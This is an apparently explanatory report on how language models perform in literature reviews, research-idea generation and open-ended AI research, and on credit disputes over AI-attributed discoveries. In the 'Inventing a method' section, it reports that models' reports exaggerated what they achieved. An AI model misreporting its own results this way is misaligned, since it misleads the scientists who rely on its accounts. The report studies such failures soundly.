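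In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 models that anyone can download on a single review, from screening to extraction. Screening scores on a measure that favours recall rose by 29 per cent when they gave the models explicit criteria and asked for reasons to exclude a paper. Combining several models' votes caught every relevant paper in a test set and cut the number of abstracts people had to read by about 90 per cent.

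Zabaleta and Lin then applied this combination to the rest of their records. To see what it had missed, they read 500 of the 36,816 records it rejected and found that two, or 0.4 per cent, were relevant. The same rate across all the rejected records would mean about 147 missed papers, compared with 1,819 found, or roughly 7 per cent of the relevant literature. Because this estimate is based on only two errors, the true number of missed papers could be anywhere from about 20 to about 500.

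Extraction remained much worse. The models identified a paper's year of publication with up to 97 per cent accuracy, but the strongest found only 30 per cent of the evaluation results that the researchers had recorded, and 25 per cent of the limitations. These models were weaker than the best commercial ones, so the figures may not apply to those. But the epidemiological test showed the same pattern. Models do well when a question has one short answer, and worse when they have to find everything of a certain kind in a long paper.

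### From the studies to a conclusion

The last stage has received less testing, and the AgentSLR evaluation did not score the reports that the software wrote. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored reports by comparing them with 86 published meta-analyses. Its best search method found 91.7 per cent of the studies in the test database that the original reviewers had included. But the reports that three models wrote from these search results listed at most 51.2 per cent of those studies.

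When Xie and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4 and gave it only the studies it was supposed to include, its reports still listed just 48 per cent of them, so poor searching was not the cause of the omissions. Some omissions may have been reasonable, since the model was given abstracts while the original reviewers could consult full papers. The model also had to choose the studies and write the report in one step, but software that searched and screened in several steps did no better overall. Across all the systems, the direction of the conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) matched that of the published review in only 51 to 62 per cent of cases.

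A report can also include the right study but overstate what it found. If a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 200 adults under 60, writing "the drug reduces pain" extends the result to people who weren't tested. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how often ten models did this in 4,900 summaries. Most of the models made broader claims than the original texts, even when asked to be accurate. Three, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in summaries by people.

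The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old, so the rates they found may not hold for current ones. But the newer models in their test tended to do worse than the older ones, so there is no reason to assume the problem will disappear as models improve. Zabaleta and Lin's result on limitations suggests one way the problem could arise in a review. If the extracted data leave out most of a study's limitations, whoever writes the synthesis won't know to qualify the finding.

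Readers may nevertheless prefer a synthesis written by a model. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that retrieves scientific papers and writes answers from them. Experts preferred its answers to ones written by other experts 51 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent when it used GPT-4o. This is impressive, but the system was answering research questions, not completing a systematic review. An expert can also prefer an answer without knowing which papers it missed, and may like a broad conclusion more than a properly qualified one.

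### Human reviewers make mistakes too

The scores so far mostly compare models with finished human reviews, which contain errors. A fairer test gives people and a model the same task and compares both with a carefully checked answer. The strongest results of this kind come from *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, in which Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues compare a review system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers.

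| Measure | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers kept in screening | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant papers rejected in screening | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The screening test covered 32,357 records from five reviews and used the original reviewers' final decisions as the correct answers. The extraction test covered 4,495 data points, and adjudicators established the correct answers by re-examining the original reviewers' data without knowing where each value came from.

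Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, which produces some of the most trusted reviews in medicine. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, and in the typical review it wrongly excluded none. With the new data, results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original searches, so the original reviewers may not have overlooked them all.

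It is less clear how much of this the model did itself. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao calls the performance "superhuman" and says that otto-SR did in two days what would take about 12 years of human work. According to the preprint's abstract, two people verified the system's output before it went into the meta-analyses. The two days probably don't include their time. The changed results are therefore evidence for the system with two human checkers, not for the system alone.

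None of the five AgentSLR models extracted data as well as otto-SR, even though all five are newer than GPT-4.1, which UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* lists among the models otto-SR uses. Differences in the tasks and in how they were scored probably explain much of the gap. The epidemiological test also required models to work out how many results a paper contained, which accuracy on a list of requested data points does not measure. Clinical trials also tend to report their results in more standard ways than outbreak studies. A score of 93 per cent on one kind of review is therefore weak evidence of performance on another kind.

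*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested a more modest use of models during six real reviews. Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while other people extracted the same data without AI. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced each item found errors in 9.0 per cent of the AI-assisted items and 11.0 per cent of the human-only ones. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5 and 2.7 per cent. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, even with older versions of Claude.

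These results are a good reason not to reject models simply because they make mistakes. But a person checked everything in the more accurate method, so the results don't show that reviewers can leave a model unsupervised. Model errors may also be less independent than human ones. Two people who screen separately will often miss different papers, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. If thousands of reviews use the same model, they may all misread the same kind of table, and running the model again may only repeat the error.

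Models do not always save time. Rupa Sarkar, who became Cochrane's editor-in-chief in March 2026, writes in Nature's *Why AI can’t be trusted to write scientific reviews* that current tools have so far made each review take longer than it would by hand, because both the tools and their users need lengthy training. Sarkar gives no figures, and the time spent on training should fall with practice. Still, Sarkar's claim covers the whole review process, whereas Gartlehner and colleagues timed only data extraction.

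Cochrane is running a trial that compares AI tools with a human-only process for screening and extraction. Under its protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, the trial measures time, accuracy and whether a tool gives the same answer twice. Cochrane chose two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and expected results in late 2026. In a joint position statement (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), Cochrane and three other review organisations hold authors ultimately responsible for their reviews, including any decision to use AI.

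### What researchers check

Most researchers who use models to read the literature are writing the background section of a paper, not a systematic review, and they have no protocol and nobody to screen the papers a second time. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight researchers, from doctoral students to faculty members, about how they use models for this work. All eight already used them, and their fields were computer science, biology, English and political science.

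Participants were wary of the models' output and checked that suggested papers existed and were relevant to their research. One biologist copied titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar. They also compared summaries with the original papers, and some preferred tools such as NotebookLM that link each statement to its source passage. Most would not let a model draft a literature review on its own. The biologist said, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't."

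The researchers had to check after each rewrite that every source still supported the sentence citing it, because a model could introduce errors while polishing a correct paragraph. Models moved citations from one claim to another and slightly changed the meaning of sentences. These errors seem easy to miss, since the paper is real, the author has read it and the citation was once in the right place.

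These checks can show that a paper the model suggested is irrelevant or that a summary it wrote is wrong, but not that it missed an important paper. To find missing papers, a researcher would have to search separately, which is much of the work they hoped to avoid. Participants did use other search tools alongside the models, but they had no benchmark for identifying missing papers, like the librarian's list in Kudelka's audit.

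They also kept no lasting record of what they had verified. Several split their work between chats so that old text would not affect new answers, which scattered the evidence of their checks. In a systematic review, the authors should be able to say who screened each paper and why they excluded any of them. In an ordinary literature review, if nobody recorded which summaries they had compared with the original papers, a co-author who asks a month later may have to check them all again.

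Eight interviews cannot show how common these habits are, and people who agree to discuss how they check AI output may be more careful than most. In the Oxford survey, most researchers said they always cross-check AI output, but this could mean anything from confirming that a paper exists to reading it in full.

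## The blind comparison of AI and human research ideas

OpenAI's usage records show that scientists sometimes ask ChatGPT to propose research questions, but they don't show whether the proposals are any good. The proposals are hard to judge just by reading them, because an idea can take months to test.

The best-known comparison of AI and human research ideas is Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Experts scored proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and in a follow-up, Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid other researchers to carry out some of the proposals. All the proposals were about prompting, or finding better ways to word requests to a language model. Prompting research needs little equipment, so one person can finish a project in three months.

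### Controlling for topic and style

Si and colleagues recruited 49 language-processing researchers to write one proposal each and 79 to review proposals. Twenty-four people did both, so 104 took part. Writers received $300, and the five with the highest scores received another $1,000.

The AI proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, software fetched related papers and the model generated 4,000 short ideas. The software discarded near-duplicates, and the model compared the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds to rank them. Reviewers scored 49 human proposals, 49 that the model had ranked highest, and 49 that Chenglei Si had picked from the model's output. Only 17 proposals were in both AI sets.

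Each human writer picked one of seven topics, such as coding or social bias, and the model wrote a proposal on the same topic. If the model had chosen its own topics, it might have favoured safe ones, and reviewers would then have been scoring the topics rather than the ideas. All the proposals followed one template, and a model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small test after this rewriting, experts could tell AI proposals from human ones only half the time, which is no better than guessing. The controls may not have removed every difference, since AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and human ones 902.

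### Higher scores for novelty

| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human | AI, ranked by the model | AI, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Reviewers rated the AI proposals 0.8 points higher for novelty, and the difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues compared individual reviews, proposals or reviewers. This gap is small but not trivial. On the very similar form that they used in the follow-up, a 5 for novelty means that an idea is too close to earlier work to justify a paper, and a 6 means that it is probably original enough. The human proposals scored slightly higher on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

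The reviewers barely agreed with one another. Si and colleagues split them into two halves and checked whether both put the same proposals near the top and the bottom. The halves agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 66 per cent for reviewers of complete papers at a major AI conference. This noise doesn't explain the gap between the groups, because reviewers did not know who had written what, but it makes any single proposal's score unreliable.

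The human writers also didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on. The experiment therefore compared the top-ranked ideas from a model's large pool with ordinary ideas that experts wrote up in about five and a half hours. This comparison is reasonable for someone who wants a quick suggestion, but it doesn't show that the model could match the ideas experts consider their best.

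### Four thousand ideas, about two hundred of them different

The model kept repeating itself, even though its instructions listed the titles of its earlier ideas and prohibited repeats. Si and colleagues used software to measure how similar the ideas were in meaning, and counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one exceeded 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were not duplicates. A different threshold would give a different number, but the model was clearly running out of new ideas.

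Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, later ran the same software on other topics and got 138 distinct ideas from 500. If the topics are comparable, the next 3,500 ideas would add only about 60 more distinct ones, fewer than two per hundred.

If a thousand scientists put the same request to the same model, many will receive the same suggestions, though one scientist who asks for ten ideas may never notice. Reviewers who score proposals one at a time cannot see the overlap, so *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares whole collections of AI ideas with the ideas in published papers. Tang and Yang found that AI ideas are more concentrated than human papers, which suggests that the problem did not end with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

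### What a hundred hours of work revealed

For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea from the original experiment. They named their preferred topics and then received an idea at random, without learning whether it came from a person or the model. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. After an average of 103 hours' work, each submitted code and a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results, also without knowing each idea's source.

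| Average score, 1 to 10 | 19 human ideas, before | 19 human ideas, after | 24 AI ideas, before | 24 AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more and ended lower on all four. When every review is counted separately, the human projects finished significantly better on everything except novelty. However, several reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. When Si and colleagues counted each project once, none of the final differences was significant, so the follow-up shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage but doesn't show that the human ideas were better.

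Luck probably explains part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored about half a point higher for expected effectiveness than AI ideas in general, while the human ones had scored about a quarter of a point lower than human ideas in general. New reviewers' scores would tend to move both groups back towards their averages even if nobody had run an experiment. That could account for up to about three-quarters of a point of the difference between the two groups, but the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell 1.8 points further than those of the human ideas.

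Most of the rest seems to come from differences in what reviewers could see. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One proposal for making models more sensitive to culture impressed them because it included ratings by native speakers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and reviewers of the finished project criticised this. Researchers replaced a planned human evaluation like this in six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving those six out did not change the result, so overambitious plans were only a small part of the problem. More often, reviewers could now see weak results, missing comparisons or high costs.

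### Why a proposal's score says little about its hypothesis

*A Survey on Hypothesis Generation for Scientific Discovery* (Alkan, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) defines a hypothesis as a tentative explanation or prediction that a test could refute. A proposal contains a hypothesis, a plan and a sales pitch, and one overall score covers all three.

The ideas' overall scores as proposals showed little correlation with their scores as completed projects. The correlation was −0.09 among the 24 AI ideas and 0.16 among the 19 human ideas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few projects, neither figure is reliably different from zero, and a moderate relationship could still exist, especially for the human ideas. Disagreement between reviewers would also hide part of any real relationship. Even so, proposal scores are a poor basis for deciding which of a growing backlog of AI-generated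 hypotheses a laboratory should test.

Reviewers agree more often about selected examples. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, concentrating on cases where experienced researchers agreed. It estimates that other researchers pick the proposal the benchmark marks as better 77 per cent of the time. But researchers who agree could still be wrong about which proposal would work.

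The score of a finished project is a better but imperfect measure. A good idea can still fail after one person has spent a hundred hours on it, and researchers may learn something from a project that refutes a plausible hypothesis even if it scores badly for effectiveness.

### Old methods under new names

Reviewers can also mistake an existing idea with an unfamiliar name for a new one. Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts AI-written research documents and told them to assume that each contained copied work and to look for the source. Of the 50 documents, 36 were proposals newly generated with Si and colleagues' software, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by a system called the AI Scientist. The experts considered only sources from before April 2024, the model's training cutoff.

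They judged that 18 of the documents either matched an earlier method step by step or took a significant part of their method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24 per cent of all the documents. Some of the other authors could not be reached.

One of the confirmed cases was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Si and colleagues' reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for AI proposals. Its method matched a 2023 paper on measuring how confident a language model is. For instance, the proposal's "resonance graph" was the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" under another name.

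The software that produced the proposals had a filter for copied ideas, but it rejected only about 1 per cent of the proposals. To test such filters, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 89 per cent of the copies when given the original paper, but only 51 per cent when it had to find the original itself. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies they tested. Finding the original among millions of papers is the difficult part, and a scientist checking an AI-generated idea would have to do the same.

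Borrowing on this scale could account for the whole novelty advantage. If reviewers who knew the sources had given 24 per cent of the AI proposals a 2 for novelty, and the rest had kept their average of 5.64, the AI average would have dropped to about 4.8, the same as the human one. But this assumes that no human proposal would lose points in the same search, and Gupta and Pruthi did not examine any. Si and colleagues' reviewers described many of the human proposals as small changes to existing methods. Gupta and Pruthi's experts were also told to look for copying, which may have made them too quick to find it, although the original authors' replies corrected some of their mistakes.

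A model can reproduce a method from its training text without anyone intending to plagiarise. The scientist who publishes the method still fails to credit its inventor. The same problem arises in disputes over discoveries credited to AI.

### Choosing the next experiment

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and newer models are much better at some parts of research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested 20 models on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. To separate judgement from programming skill, they limited the model under test to describing experiments and interpreting the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and returned the results. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful AI chip.

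They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same programming model but could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison:

efficiency = computing time the best expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the model's efficiency would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably faster than the best expert on a typical problem, but by an uncertain margin. The best expert was also chosen from only about three per problem. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run.

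An efficiency of 2.3 does not mean that the model's final results were 2.3 times as good. Since December 2025, the leading models have mostly become faster at getting to a good result. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has kept doubling about every 15 months.

The strongest human experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake random variation for a real improvement.

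Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature for the components of 540 final solutions. Most solutions adjusted a known recipe or combined known parts, a few changed a part substantially, and none contained a new part. This is weak evidence that models cannot invent, because none of the human experts' solutions contained a new part either. The problems seem to have rewarded good combinations of existing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so the models never had to decide what was worth studying.

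### Inventing a method

The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly by having models try to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent.

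Both models' reports exaggerated the models' achievements, which could mislead a scientist who reads only the report. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human technique, so their results don't show whether they devised their approach or recalled it.

The models were also compared with a human success rather than a typical human attempt, because researchers seldom publish techniques that failed. Another human team with the same budget might also have fallen well short. Because the test was based on one technique, it cannot show how models would do on others.

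### Carrying a question through to a paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave models more freedom. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 work on each for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for experiments. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

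The model did almost all of the engineering itself, including hundreds of experiments and many repairs. Its initial hypotheses were also good, and both graders found them similar to their own first approaches. But it abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the work on personas, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. One grader objected that it concluded that no usable signal existed after a few had failed.

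Across up to fifteen rounds of review, the model's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The model responded by adding caveats to its claims instead of changing the research, and finished with more than half of its budget for AI use unspent.

The graders knew that a model had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The research team was not neutral either. Its leaders acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself. Neither bias seems large enough to explain scores this low, especially since the AI reviewer found the same faults. GPT-5.6 Sol, working with different software on one of the two questions, failed in much the same way, but two questions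 are a very small sample.

Newer models may not have overcome these weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt.

### The same model near expert level and far below it

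| Test | What the model received | What it had to supply | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2024 | A topic | A proposal | Reviewers' opinion of the text |
| Si and colleagues, 2025 | A topic | A proposal for a person to carry out | Reviewers' opinion of the finished project |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem and a way to score solutions | A series of experiments | The score |
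| Owen and Bye | A goal and a budget | A new technique | Its gain compared with a human technique |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Everything from hypotheses to paper | The original authors' opinion |

The novelty scores from 2024 are compatible with the lack of new components in 2026 because the standards were different. Reviewers called a proposal novel if they had not seen anything like it, so an unfamiliar combination of known parts could qualify. Jaffe and Sherburn called a solution invented only if it had at least one part that a literature search did not find.

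The contrast between choosing experiments well and failing at a whole project is sharper, and differences between models do not explain it. Claude Opus 4.8, whose papers the original authors rejected, also took Jaffe and Sherburn's test and had an efficiency of 0.84, close to that of the best experts, although the margin of error was wide. Its efficiency was 0.80 when it also wrote its own code, so programming was not the obstacle.

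The most likely explanation is that Jaffe and Sherburn's test gave a score after every experiment, which showed whether the last idea had helped. With an open question, a researcher who gets a disappointing result must decide whether the hypothesis was wrong or the test was too weak, and this is where Opus 4.8 made mistakes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts did not attempt the harder version. But the drop is consistent with this explanation, and scientists who ask a model for a hypothesis can seldom supply a score.

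## Disputes over the origin of results credited to AI

Few of scientists' requests to a model lead to a discovery, but one discovery can change what a whole field believes. In three prominent cases, scientists had already done similar work but had not published all of it, and people disagreed about how much of the result the model reached on its own.

### Google's co-scientist and an unpublished answer

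José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. One type, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal island (cf-PICI), makes its own protein shell to carry its DNA. But it has no tail, the part a phage uses to attach to a bacterium and inject its DNA. A tail usually fits only certain bacteria, so it was unclear how the same cf-PICIs had got into several species. After years of experiments, Penadés's team found that cf-PICIs take tails from different phages, which lets them enter different hosts.

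Before publishing this, the team put the question to the AI co-scientist that Google announced in February 2025. In it, several copies of Gemini propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in pairs and rework the best ones. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's answer, according to the team's account of the test, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*. The BBC, in a report quoted on Slashdot, said the system took two days and that nobody in the team had shared the finding.

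But the system's input included a 2023 paper by the same team, which reported that cf-PICIs take phage tails. The researchers then thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system therefore had to go only one step beyond a published finding, although that step had delayed the team. It may have succeeded because it did not account for the limit the researchers had assumed. Penadés accepted that all the pieces were already published and credited the system with putting them together.

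Google's comparison of the system's two days with the team's roughly ten years of work is misleading. The team spent much of that time on experiments, which the system did not do, and the system started from a paper that had taken the team eight years to produce.

Penadés has a better argument for the system's usefulness. In remarks quoted in an online discussion, *sparks of original thought*, he said that its four other hypotheses all made sense, and that his team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. That hypothesis can't have come from the team's own unpublished work, but it was still only a plausible idea. Penadés is also a co-author of Google's paper on the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, so he is not an outside judge.

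### Anthropic's enzyme system and the Copenhagen drafts

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA that led to today's best-known gene-editing tools. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the model had "only high-level direction from our scientists".

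*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the search. The Anthropic team chose one family of enzymes, the reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Copies of Claude then searched a very large collection of protein data for these enzymes and examined the DNA around them. About 950 copies analysed more than 200,000 sequences in 21 hours, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026).

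In some very large phages, the agents found a reverse transcriptase beside a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Yoon and colleagues named these enzymes ARTs. Laboratory work showed that the repeats are highly active when such a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, but in early October nobody knew what the system does. The biologist Lucas Harrington sees this as the main problem with calling it a discovery. He argued that spotting a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

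Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist from the University of Copenhagen, had a different objection. He told *The New York Times* that the Copenhagen team had worked on ARTs for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*. The team had published nothing on ARTs but had shared drafts with Claude. Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

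Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on what users type, and that its molecular biology team has no access to those records. The first point does not contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. If the other two are correct, they rule out the most direct ways the drafts could have influenced the result, but only Anthropic has the records needed to check them.

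Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. Hunt reports that Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the announcement suggested. The paper partly supports this, since people chose the enzyme family. Bacterial reverse transcriptases were already known to occur beside partner genes and unusual RNA, so this choice pointed the agents towards a promising area, though it did not identify which of the 200,000 sequences to pick out.

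### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or can "blow up" by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how thick it is) and f any outside force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen under a smooth outside force, and the official statement of the problem allows such a force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

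A few hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published a statement about the events leading up to it. Buckmaster had worked on closely related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, heavily and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI said only that the model did not look up user data.

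Buckmaster also says that OpenAI offered to let Buckmaster write up its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because of Alpöge's employer.

OpenAI says that it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set its new model to work on all the open ones. It denies accessing the two mathematicians' data. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company at first said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. De-identifying data removes names and other personal details but can leave a mathematical idea intact. OpenAI later said that an investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the proof. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared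 to differ.

The two sides agree that OpenAI began work on the problem after hearing that others had made progress. They dispute whether OpenAI also knew, or its model had absorbed, anything about how Buckmaster and Alpöge were approaching it. Even a vague rumour of progress is useful, because it suggests that a problem is within reach of current methods and so helps a company decide whether to spend millions of dollars on it.

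In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, again with a great deal of help from AI, that blow-up can happen without an outside force. In *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*, Shaw (2026) describes this as closing a loophole in OpenAI's result. Their proof is a major result, but it doesn't show where OpenAI's proof came from.

### Is it true, is it new, and did the model reach it independently?

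Arguments about these cases often mix up three questions, each of which needs different evidence:

| Case | Is it true? | Is it new? | Did the model reach it independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-scientist | Laboratory experiments | Comparison with the team's 2023 paper | Repeated runs without that paper |
| Enzyme system | DNA databases for the pattern, experiments for its function | Comparison with dated Copenhagen drafts | The agents' full instructions and Anthropic's training records |
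| Navier–Stokes | The Lean check | Comparison with earlier papers and with Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts | OpenAI's first instructions and training records |

Truth is the easiest of the three to establish, and in mathematics doing so no longer requires trusting the author. The Lean check would be just as convincing if OpenAI had copied the whole proof. The mathematician Olga Holtz similarly argued, in a post listed by Torres (2026) in *No. 025*, that such a check cannot by itself show who deserves credit or whether the process was fair.

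A result can be new to the published literature but already known to a laboratory that has not published it, as may have been the case with ARTs and a laboratory in Copenhagen. A search of published papers can establish whether a result had already been published, but only dated drafts can establish whether a laboratory already had it. The search also has to look for the same idea in different words, since Gupta and Pruthi found AI-written proposals that presented existing methods under new names.

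Independence is the hardest to establish, because an idea can reach a model through its training text, documents supplied with the request, or the instructions people write. A complete log would include the last two but not the first. Yoon and colleagues report that in the session transcripts Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. They also traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude could spot the pattern without having read about it. To test Mestre's explanation, Anthropic could give the agents several enzyme families chosen at random, with the same instructions for each, and report every search, including those that found nothing.

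Similarity between two results is weak evidence of copying when both groups could draw on the same sources. Buckmaster credits the basic approach to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose work was also available to OpenAI's model. Biologists in Copenhagen and San Francisco can likewise search the same DNA databases. A shared mistake or an odd, unnecessary step in the argument would be much stronger evidence.

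Torres says that the mathematician Andreas Thom and a colleague suspected their ChatGPT conversations had contributed to another of OpenAI's results, and suggests a pattern. But some coincidences are to be expected, because many mathematicians discuss famous open problems with ChatGPT. Whenever OpenAI's models solve one, some of those people will have been working on it, whether or not the company used their conversations.

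OpenAI's manuscript lists only "OpenAI" as the author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by a Belgian researcher, objects that readers therefore cannot tell what came from earlier work, the company's staff or the agents.

### When a model's agreement is evidence

Where an idea came from can affect what others should believe, as well as who gets credit. Two groups that reach the same hypothesis separately each give some support to the other, but if one got it from the other, there is only one group's reasoning to rely on, however many times the hypothesis appears.

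Suppose a laboratory gives its unpublished hypothesis a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a model then proposes the same hypothesis. The laboratory's new level of confidence should be:

new confidence = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the laboratory's earlier confidence in the hypothesis, a is the chance that the model would propose the hypothesis if it were true, and b is the chance that it would do so if it were false. In the table, a model that has not seen the laboratory's draft proposes the hypothesis six times as often when it is true as when it is false. A model that has absorbed the draft nearly always repeats the hypothesis. All the numbers are invented.

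| Chance that the model absorbed the draft | a | b | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 20% | 43% | 23% | 65% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 50% |

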